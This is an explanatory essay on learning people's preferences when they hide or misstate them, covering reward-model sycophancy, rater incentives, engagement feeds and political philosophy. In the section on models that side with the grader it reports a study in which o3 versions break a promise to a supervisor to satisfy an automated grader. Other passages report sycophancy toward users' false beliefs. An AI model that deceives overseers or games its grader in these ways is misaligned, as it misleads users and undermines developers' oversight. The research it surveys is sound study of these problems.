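The reward model's score is r, and β is how hard the company optimises for it. Suppose that before this optimisation a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 55% of the time. The noisy-choice formula gives a score difference of ln(55/45) = 0.2, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 11/9. The chatbot agrees 40% of the time at β = 5 and 65% of the time at β = 10. If raters had preferred the agreeing response only 45% of the time, agreement would have fallen to about 3% at β = 10.

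Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested something false. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, the models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Picking the top-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

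Raters might reward agreement with a user they know is wrong because it seems supportive, or they might share the user's mistake. A rater who shares the mistake is answering honestly, so neither privacy nor an appeal for candour would change the rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people write the questions and judge the answers, which would make shared mistakes less common but might not make raters any less polite. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, is only weak evidence that shared mistakes contribute, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered.

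Language models would sometimes flatter users even if human raters were perfectly candid. Companies increasingly use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points with no further training.

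### Models that side with the grader

A model trained on rewards could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model had learned about the reward and checking whether its behaviour changed.

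Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

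| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Similarly, on harmless matters of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little over the run. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

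OpenAI did not release these versions of o3. The grader in the documents was a program, so the experiment isn't evidence that human raters misreport their views. But a model that follows its grader this closely would also follow the grader's mistakes, so distorted ratings could do more damage to it than to a model that had learned what its developers intended.

### Making honesty the best strategy

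Some researchers have looked for ways to combine ratings so that nobody gains by misreporting. Suppose three raters decide how cautious a chatbot should be, and their true preferences are 40, 50 and 80 out of 100. If the company takes the average, honest answers give 57, and the third rater can raise this to 63 by claiming to want 100. If it takes the median, the result is 50 whether or not the third rater exaggerates.

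Chatbots involve far more than one number, and ensuring that raters are honest can then make the model much worse. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k raters, any method that makes honesty always the best strategy can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the benefit of the best possible model. This limit comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Their own method uses medians and cautious estimates. Under certain assumptions, it leaves raters little to gain from lying and approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

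This work assumes that raters want to steer the finished model. An activist might, but Amina mostly wants to keep her job, so changing how the company combines ratings would not affect her reasons for choosing the polite answer.

Changing what she is paid for might. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charges or payments calculated so that each rater does best by reporting truthfully. Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers correlate with those of other raters, so nobody needs to know the right answer. However, if everyone simply chose the longer response, they would agree perfectly without reading a word. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that such arrangements can pay better than honesty, and proposes payment rules to prevent this. There are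 other weaknesses:

- The usual guarantee requires all raters to start with the same expectations, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the biggest practical barrier. A large and diverse pool can make up for this in theory.
- The guarantee can fail if raters care about something other than their average score, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no earlier scheme avoided this problem without strong assumptions.

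*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that occasionally comparing raters' answers with those of a trusted evaluator gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes. This works well for grading student essays, where teaching assistants can do the checking. But if raters are asked which of two jokes is funnier, a rater would have an incentive to guess the evaluator's taste instead of giving their own opinion.

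### What clicks measure

Recommendation feeds on social media learn mostly from clicks, likes and viewing time. People usually scroll alone, so social pressure should affect these signals less than it affects survey answers. But what people engage with can still differ from what they would choose on reflection.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has a considered side, which weighs whether more content is worth the time, and an impulsive side, which sometimes keeps going regardless. The platform observes only how much the user consumes.

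In a simplified version, Zoe opens a video app before bed. On reflection, she values the first video at 4 and each further one at −1, because she would rather sleep. After each video, she starts another on impulse with probability p, so she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos on average.

| Chance that impulse starts another video | Average videos watched | Value to Zoe on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
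| 80% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | −5 |

A company that maximised viewing time would choose the feed in the last row, which is the worst for Zoe. If she foresaw this, she would delete the app and her viewing would fall to zero. Until then, the data would look the same as if she loved the videos. More privacy would not help, because Zoe isn't misrepresenting anything. Her clicks accurately reflect one of her preferences but are a poor guide to another, and which preference should count is a separate question.

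Feeds may also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They offer a theory of such changes but no measurements. If they are right, later clicks partly reflect the feed's influence.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited about 800 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set came from the top of the user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other contained the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each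 tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Each user rated both sets, so differences between users can't explain any difference in ratings between the sets.

Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, 46% expressed hostility toward the other party, compared with 38% in the chronological set. Anger appeared in 62% of the algorithm's political tweets and 52% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones.

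The researchers then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but may also have favoured tweets that users already agreed with.

This is good evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile political tweets and that users said they did not want them. It is weaker evidence about what users really wanted. Some may have understated how much they enjoy insults about the other party, because admitting it to a researcher is a little embarrassing. Others may have sincerely not wanted the tweets but clicked on impulse. The audit also measured only one version of the algorithm and did not test whether months of hostile tweets change people's politics.

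### What people were willing to write

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, much of it public, which record what people were willing to write. This can differ from what they think. Suppose 40% of people hold an unpopular view but post about it half as often as everyone else posts the opposite. The view will then appear in only 25% of posts on the subject (0.2/0.8), and collecting more posts will not correct this. Other views may be overrepresented, since people with extreme views may write more. Researchers have measured how models answer, but tracing an answer back to what people left unsaid is much harder.

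In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared American opinion polls with the answers of nine language models, all now several generations old. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback leaned more toward the views of liberal and well-educated people than models trained only on text did. One of them tended to assign nearly all its probability to a single answer, which hid the disagreement among real respondents. Human feedback therefore seems to have added a distortion, though the comparison can't show whether the cause was the raters' opinions, their guidelines or something else.

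Models also give flattering answers about themselves. In *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (2024), Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave standard personality questionnaires to GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and other models. When a prompt included more of the questions, which made it clearer that this was a personality test, the models' answers moved toward desirable traits such as emotional stability. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Rewording the questions did not remove the effect, and reversing them only reduced it, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain it.

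In people, a shift like this would suggest that they care how they appear to others. A model may instead be reproducing how people fill in questionnaires, or its training may have rewarded a pleasant manner. Neither explanation requires the model to be hiding a more accurate view of itself.

### Whether models act as they say they would

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle and then gave them specific choices where it seemed to apply. They wrote 23 general questions, reworded each one ten ways, and calculated how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the specific choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

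Not all of these shifts are contradictions. In one test, a model answers a question about whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". It has no neutral option, and either answer is a guess about one nurse. In another, it answers a question about whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, then plays a man named Peter who must choose between two women. Peter's taste can differ from most people's. As with human attitudes, general opinions predict specific acts poorly, so the averages probably overstate how often the models contradicted their stated principles.

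This kind of inconsistency still matters when a model chooses for someone. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. They fitted the noisy-choice model to the results and calculated what each feature was worth in money. For example, if a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's value and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the implied price of the view is HK$300. The language models' choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than guests' choices had in an earlier study. Several smaller models kept choosing whichever room came first, so their choices revealed no usable preference.

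Describing the user as a student on a tight budget lowered the implied prices, and describing the user as a business traveller whose company was paying raised them. These are sensible guesses about an unknown customer. But the study included no real customers, so it can't show whether the models would have chosen well for a particular person, such as a student who had saved all year for a room with a view.

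## Which preferences a system should learn

Even if a system could learn what each person privately wants, its designers would still have to decide whether it should act on those wants. Khalid, in Riyadh, thinks women should be free to take jobs, but says otherwise in company because he expects his neighbours to disapprove. Greg, in Pittsburgh, would like fewer immigrants in his neighbourhood and hides it for the same reason. Each city uses a system to plan services around what residents want. Riyadh is considering job training for women, and Pittsburgh is considering an advice centre for immigrants.

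### Acting on private wishes

The simplest answer is that private wishes are the real ones and social pressure distorts them. People live with the results of their choices far more than their neighbours do. Farah orders the vegetarian dish at work to please her colleagues, but she gains nothing if a meal planner serves it to her at home. Relying on public statements can also keep a whole city mistaken about what its people want. If most men in Riyadh privately agree with Khalid, a system that learned from what they say aloud would reject training that most of them support. Its decision would then look like further evidence that they opposed it.

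In Pittsburgh, though, the same rule would count Greg's wish to keep immigrants away. A supporter of the rule might answer that other residents can outweigh him, but they won't always. Suppose 60 residents would each gain 1 point of satisfaction from excluding an immigrant family from a community garden, and the family would lose 40 points. Excluding the family would raise total satisfaction by 20 points.

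The city could give everyone a right to a plot, but the political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks this is not enough. In *Laundering preferences* (1995), he points out that rights rule out certain results, but the wishes behind those results still count in every other decision. The same 60 residents might each gain half a point from having the family's plot in the far corner, while the family would lose 5 points. The right to a plot doesn't forbid this, and the residents' total gain of 30 points outweighs the family's loss. If the system gave no weight to the wish to avoid immigrants, the family would get an ordinary plot. Goodin also argues that counting degrading wishes insults the people they are about, even when those wishes are outweighed.

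A system meant to serve people's wishes needs a reason to ignore Greg's. Goodin looks for one among Greg's other wishes. Greg may wish he didn't feel this way, as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Or he may accept a bargain in which nobody's dislike of their neighbours counts, because some of his neighbours may dislike his religion. Neither reason applies if Greg is proud of his view and belongs to a majority that will never need the bargain's protection.

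Goodin also cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that we care about satisfying other people's wishes out of sympathy, and that sympathy can't require us to help sadists, however many of them there are. This argument doesn't depend on Greg's agreement. But it involves a moral judgement about which wishes deserve sympathy, so a system that used it would not be acting only on what people privately want.

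A narrower version of the view is easier to defend. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) argues that private preferences are a suitable guide for shoppers, whose choices mainly affect themselves, but not for citizens, whose choices affect others who may object. Elster was writing about voting, but the distinction also applies to Khalid and Greg, because both men's views are about how other people may live. Even in Khalid's case, the women's own wishes are a better reason to offer the training than his.

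Another way to separate the two men is by whether their silence is bad. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, argues that self-censorship is harmful to the extent that people give in to others' judgement of what they may say or believe, and benign when they hold back because of their own judgement. Khalid gives in to a judgement he doesn't share. Greg does too if he sees nothing wrong with his view, but not if he keeps quiet because he thinks voicing it would be cruel. The test depends on a person's reason for silence, not on the merit of the view they hide, so it can't justify acting on Khalid's hidden view and ignoring Greg's.

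Matthew Festenstein's test in *Self censorship for democrats* might distinguish Khalid's case from Greg's. It separates silence caused by a problematic power relationship from silence out of tact or prudence. If the pressure on Khalid is unjust and the pressure on Greg is not, only Khalid's silence is a problem. But, as Elford objects, this requires first deciding which kinds of power are problematic.

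### Acting on what people can defend in public

Perhaps Greg's public statement is better than his private wish. Elster describes a theory, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public debate improves what people want. People arguing for a policy in public can't just say that it benefits them. They have to appeal to the common good, even if insincerely, and may eventually come to hold the preferences they were faking. Elster later called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" (quoted in an ArgLab colloquium announcement). Greg would struggle to justify his wish to the immigrants who need the advice centre, and on this theory that is a reason to give it less weight.

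Goodin adds that public statements need not be false, because people have several sets of preferences and use different ones in different settings. He cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that people often voted differently on public works than they had said they would. During the discussions, the good of the community had come to matter more to them.

People also seem to value the future differently as citizens than when they save for themselves. At mid-twentieth-century death rates, a forty-year-old in India had reason to discount future benefits by 2.15% a year, because of the risk of dying before enjoying them. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away is worth about 35% as much as the same benefit today. Yet people vote for projects that will bring benefits only after they are dead. A system that learned from their personal savings would underestimate how much they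 care about such projects.

Elster is sympathetic to the theory but lists several ways it can fail. Members of a group can reinforce one another's errors. They can also sincerely change their minds just to match the majority, so Elster would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. People can find public-spirited reasons for whatever benefits them, often by adopting an economic theory on which their own gain is good for everyone. In the debating tournaments, debaters' beliefs shifted toward whichever side they had drawn, which adds to this concern.

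Stating a view in public can also make people reluctant to change it. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to stand by what they first said.

Khalid's case is the most serious problem for this theory. In Pittsburgh, an audience discouraged hostility to immigrants, but Saudi men imagined an audience that discouraged them from supporting women's work. If public pressure filters out whatever the neighbours seem to dislike, how good the result is depends on the neighbours' values, or on what people think those values are.

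A defender could reply that Khalid went along with a view he thought was common but never had to justify anything, and that being watched is different from having to give reasons. Saudi men who often discussed the subject also misjudged one another less. The reply is good, but it greatly limits what a system could learn from, because likes, posts and most survey answers are public or semi-public yet rarely require people to explain themselves to those affected.

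### Acting on what people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi proposed going by what a person would want if they had the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for making a choice, rather than by their private wishes or public statements as they stand. This explains why a system shouldn't act on preferences that rest on mistakes. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of a false claim about side effects wants to stay healthy, and a system that learned only to help them avoid vaccines would fail them. Similarly, Greg may oppose the advice centre only because he wrongly believes that it will raise his taxes.

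Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that removing people's mistakes may not reveal a consistent preference. They cite an experiment in which students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but no fact about mugs shows which price is correct. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack to eat a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. It is just as unclear whether the late-afternoon choices or the earlier ones show what they really want.

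Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning may not stop people's choices from depending on how options are presented. They imagine a man, Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on what is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has perfect self-control, enormous intelligence and all published information. SuperReasoner might still be more tempted by cream cake when it is at the front, because noticing it first isn't an error of reasoning. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who assume otherwise picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity.

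Defenders of informed preferences usually reply that they only have to say what a person would choose under better conditions, whether or not that preference already exists, so they don't need an inner agent. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the standard against this objection and four others. The reply doesn't settle what to do if someone would choose differently under two equally good sets of conditions.

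The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest relying only on preferences that stay the same across contexts. Suppose one person values the mug at $7.12 when selling it and $3.12 when choosing between it and money. A system could safely conclude that they prefer the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug. It couldn't tell whether they prefer the mug to $5, so it would have to ask. This rule is sensible for mugs, but it could leave a system with few preferences to rely on in politics, where people's answers depend so much on who is listening.

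The problem is harder when a group has shaped what someone values. Elford describes Deborah, an atheist who keeps quiet because the people around her call atheism evil, and Hercule, who has heard the same message so often that he now accepts it. Deborah would reveal her view in private, but privacy wouldn't change Hercule's answer because he isn't hiding a different view. If he believes false claims about how atheists behave, accurate information might change his mind. But if the message has changed what he finds sacred or disgusting, there may be no factual error to correct. Removing every value he learned from other people wouldn't reveal the real Hercule either, because it would remove most of what makes him who he is.

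Elster tries to distinguish a person's own values from those that come from conformity, from a wish to be different, or from no longer wanting what seems out of reach. He admits he can't give a positive definition of a person's own values. A woman in Riyadh who says she has never wanted a job may have stopped wanting one because she expected never to have the chance, or she may prefer to be at home. Giving her real job offers and asking again would provide better evidence than guessing what an ideally informed version of her would say.

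Kanwal and Tran respond to such difficulties by dividing preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They argue that it is unclear which layer should have authority, and that using an AI system can change all of them. They therefore propose limits on how a system may change a person. One limit is on conflict between the layers:

J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

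Here D is the amount of conflict at each point in time, γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε (epsilon) is the most conflict the system may cause. Another constraint limits how much the person may regret what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end.

The app could meet both of these limits by making Zoe, who watches videos when she would rather sleep, care less about her health. Suppose the conflict between her urge to watch and her wish to sleep is 0.5 each night. With γ = 1, this adds up to 5 over ten nights, which would break a limit of 3. But the app could stay within the limit by weakening her wish to sleep until the nightly conflict was only 0.1. She would then have few regrets, so the app would meet both limits. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation, which could rule this out. Those limits would need a definition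 of manipulation that doesn't depend on whether the person ends up content.

### Acting on norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of targeting preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. For example, residents might agree that a city's planning system should behave like a good civil servant. It would then ignore residents' dislike of immigrants when it considered the advice centre, and would never tell Khalid's neighbours what he thinks. Nobody would have to decide which of Greg's preferences was the real one.

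*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea. Basing a system's principles on agreement keeps any party from simply imposing its view on the others, and helps explain why different kinds of system may need different principles. Real negotiations are far too slow for most decisions, so the paper proposes that systems use quicker approximations of what people would agree to. For instance, a planning system might follow a standing rule for routine requests and consider each party's likely objections only in unusual cases.

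The gap between what people say and what they think also affects negotiated norms, because people state their agreement in front of others. If men in Riyadh had negotiated the norms in public, many who privately supported women's work might have accepted a rule against it because each thought that few others shared his view. An anonymous survey before the negotiation would help, as it did in the Saudi experiment, but it wouldn't help people who weren't invited to negotiate or who couldn't hold out for better terms.

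Preferences still matter in two ways. Discussion has to end at some point, as Elster notes, and people who still disagree need a way to combine their preferences, such as a vote. A system that follows good norms also has to find out what its users want. The norms for a travel agent include respecting the customer's taste, so an assistant booking a hotel for a student has to know whether she would pay extra for a view. A system can learn from norms whose preferences matter for a decision and which ones to ignore, but norms can't replace preferences altogether.

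### Whether moral views are a bid for status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raises a more basic worry in "Morality is Scary" (2021). Dai suggests that most people's moral views come largely from competition for status. Groups admire members who display the right values, so people sincerely adopt those values and try to outdo one another. This competition can push a group toward kindness or persecution.

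If Dai is correct, this is a problem for both informed preferences and negotiated norms, which rely on people trying to work out what is right. People who reflect in order to win admiration might use a clever machine to find better arguments for whatever their group already rewards, and more reflection could then make their values more extreme.

A view can be right even if people adopted it for the wrong reasons. Some of those who campaigned against slavery may have enjoyed their friends' admiration, and slavery was still wrong. But this doesn't help a designer recognise good values when people still disagree about them. In one study, the side that debaters drew made little difference to their charitable giving, which is some evidence that moral commitments don't simply follow rewards. But the study tested the effect of only one debate, whereas a group can reward its members for a lifetime.

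Someone in an online discussion of the problem suggested asking 20 groups of philosophers for their conclusions, choosing one group at random and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Each group would have a 5% chance of influencing the outcome, and its members would get little credit in their working lives. This might weaken their desire for public acclaim, but the philosophers would still want to impress one another.

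### The danger of exposing people

A system that can recover hidden views could also expose the people who hold them. *The night of August 4, 1789* (Elster, 2007) describes how members of France's revolutionary assembly usually voted by standing or staying seated. If the result was in doubt, they voted one by one in a roll call, which made it easier for the crowd in the galleries to see who had opposed a measure. Members felt more vulnerable in these votes. A system that infers opinions could be more dangerous, because it could attribute a position to someone who had never voted or spoken.

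Many of those attributions would be wrong. Suppose 5% of a city's million residents secretly oppose the government, and a system classifies 90% of opponents and 90% of everyone else correctly. It would identify 45,000 of the 50,000 opponents, but it would also flag 95,000 people who were not opponents, about two thirds of its list. Those wrongly flagged would find it hard to clear their names, because an official who believes that dissenters hide their views would expect real dissenters to deny their opposition too.

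Publishing only group totals is much safer and is often all that is needed. The Saudi researchers changed men's behaviour by telling them how many others had agreed, without revealing who. But totals can expose people in small groups. If nine employees give new software an average rating of 60, and the average falls to 56 when Maria adds hers, anyone can work out that she rated it 20. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, the total reveals everyone's view.

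It also matters who sees the totals. If everyone in a dictatorship learned that most people opposed the government, they might find the courage to protest. If only the government knew, it could send police to the districts where opposition was growing.

Fear of exposure can also make the data unreliable. If Farah learned that her employer could see what she orders at home, she might choose the vegetarian dish there as well, and her private choices would be no more informative than her public ones. She might do this even if her employer never looked. Elford gives the example of Nathan, a student who hides his political opinions because he has good reason to believe that professors mark students down for them, although they do not.

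A system can sometimes help people without guessing about them. A meal planner could offer Farah a burger among several dishes, without recording that she seems to be hiding a dislike of vegetarian food. Riyadh's planning system could show every resident the results of an anonymous survey on women's work. Khalid could then decide for himself whether to say what he thinks.
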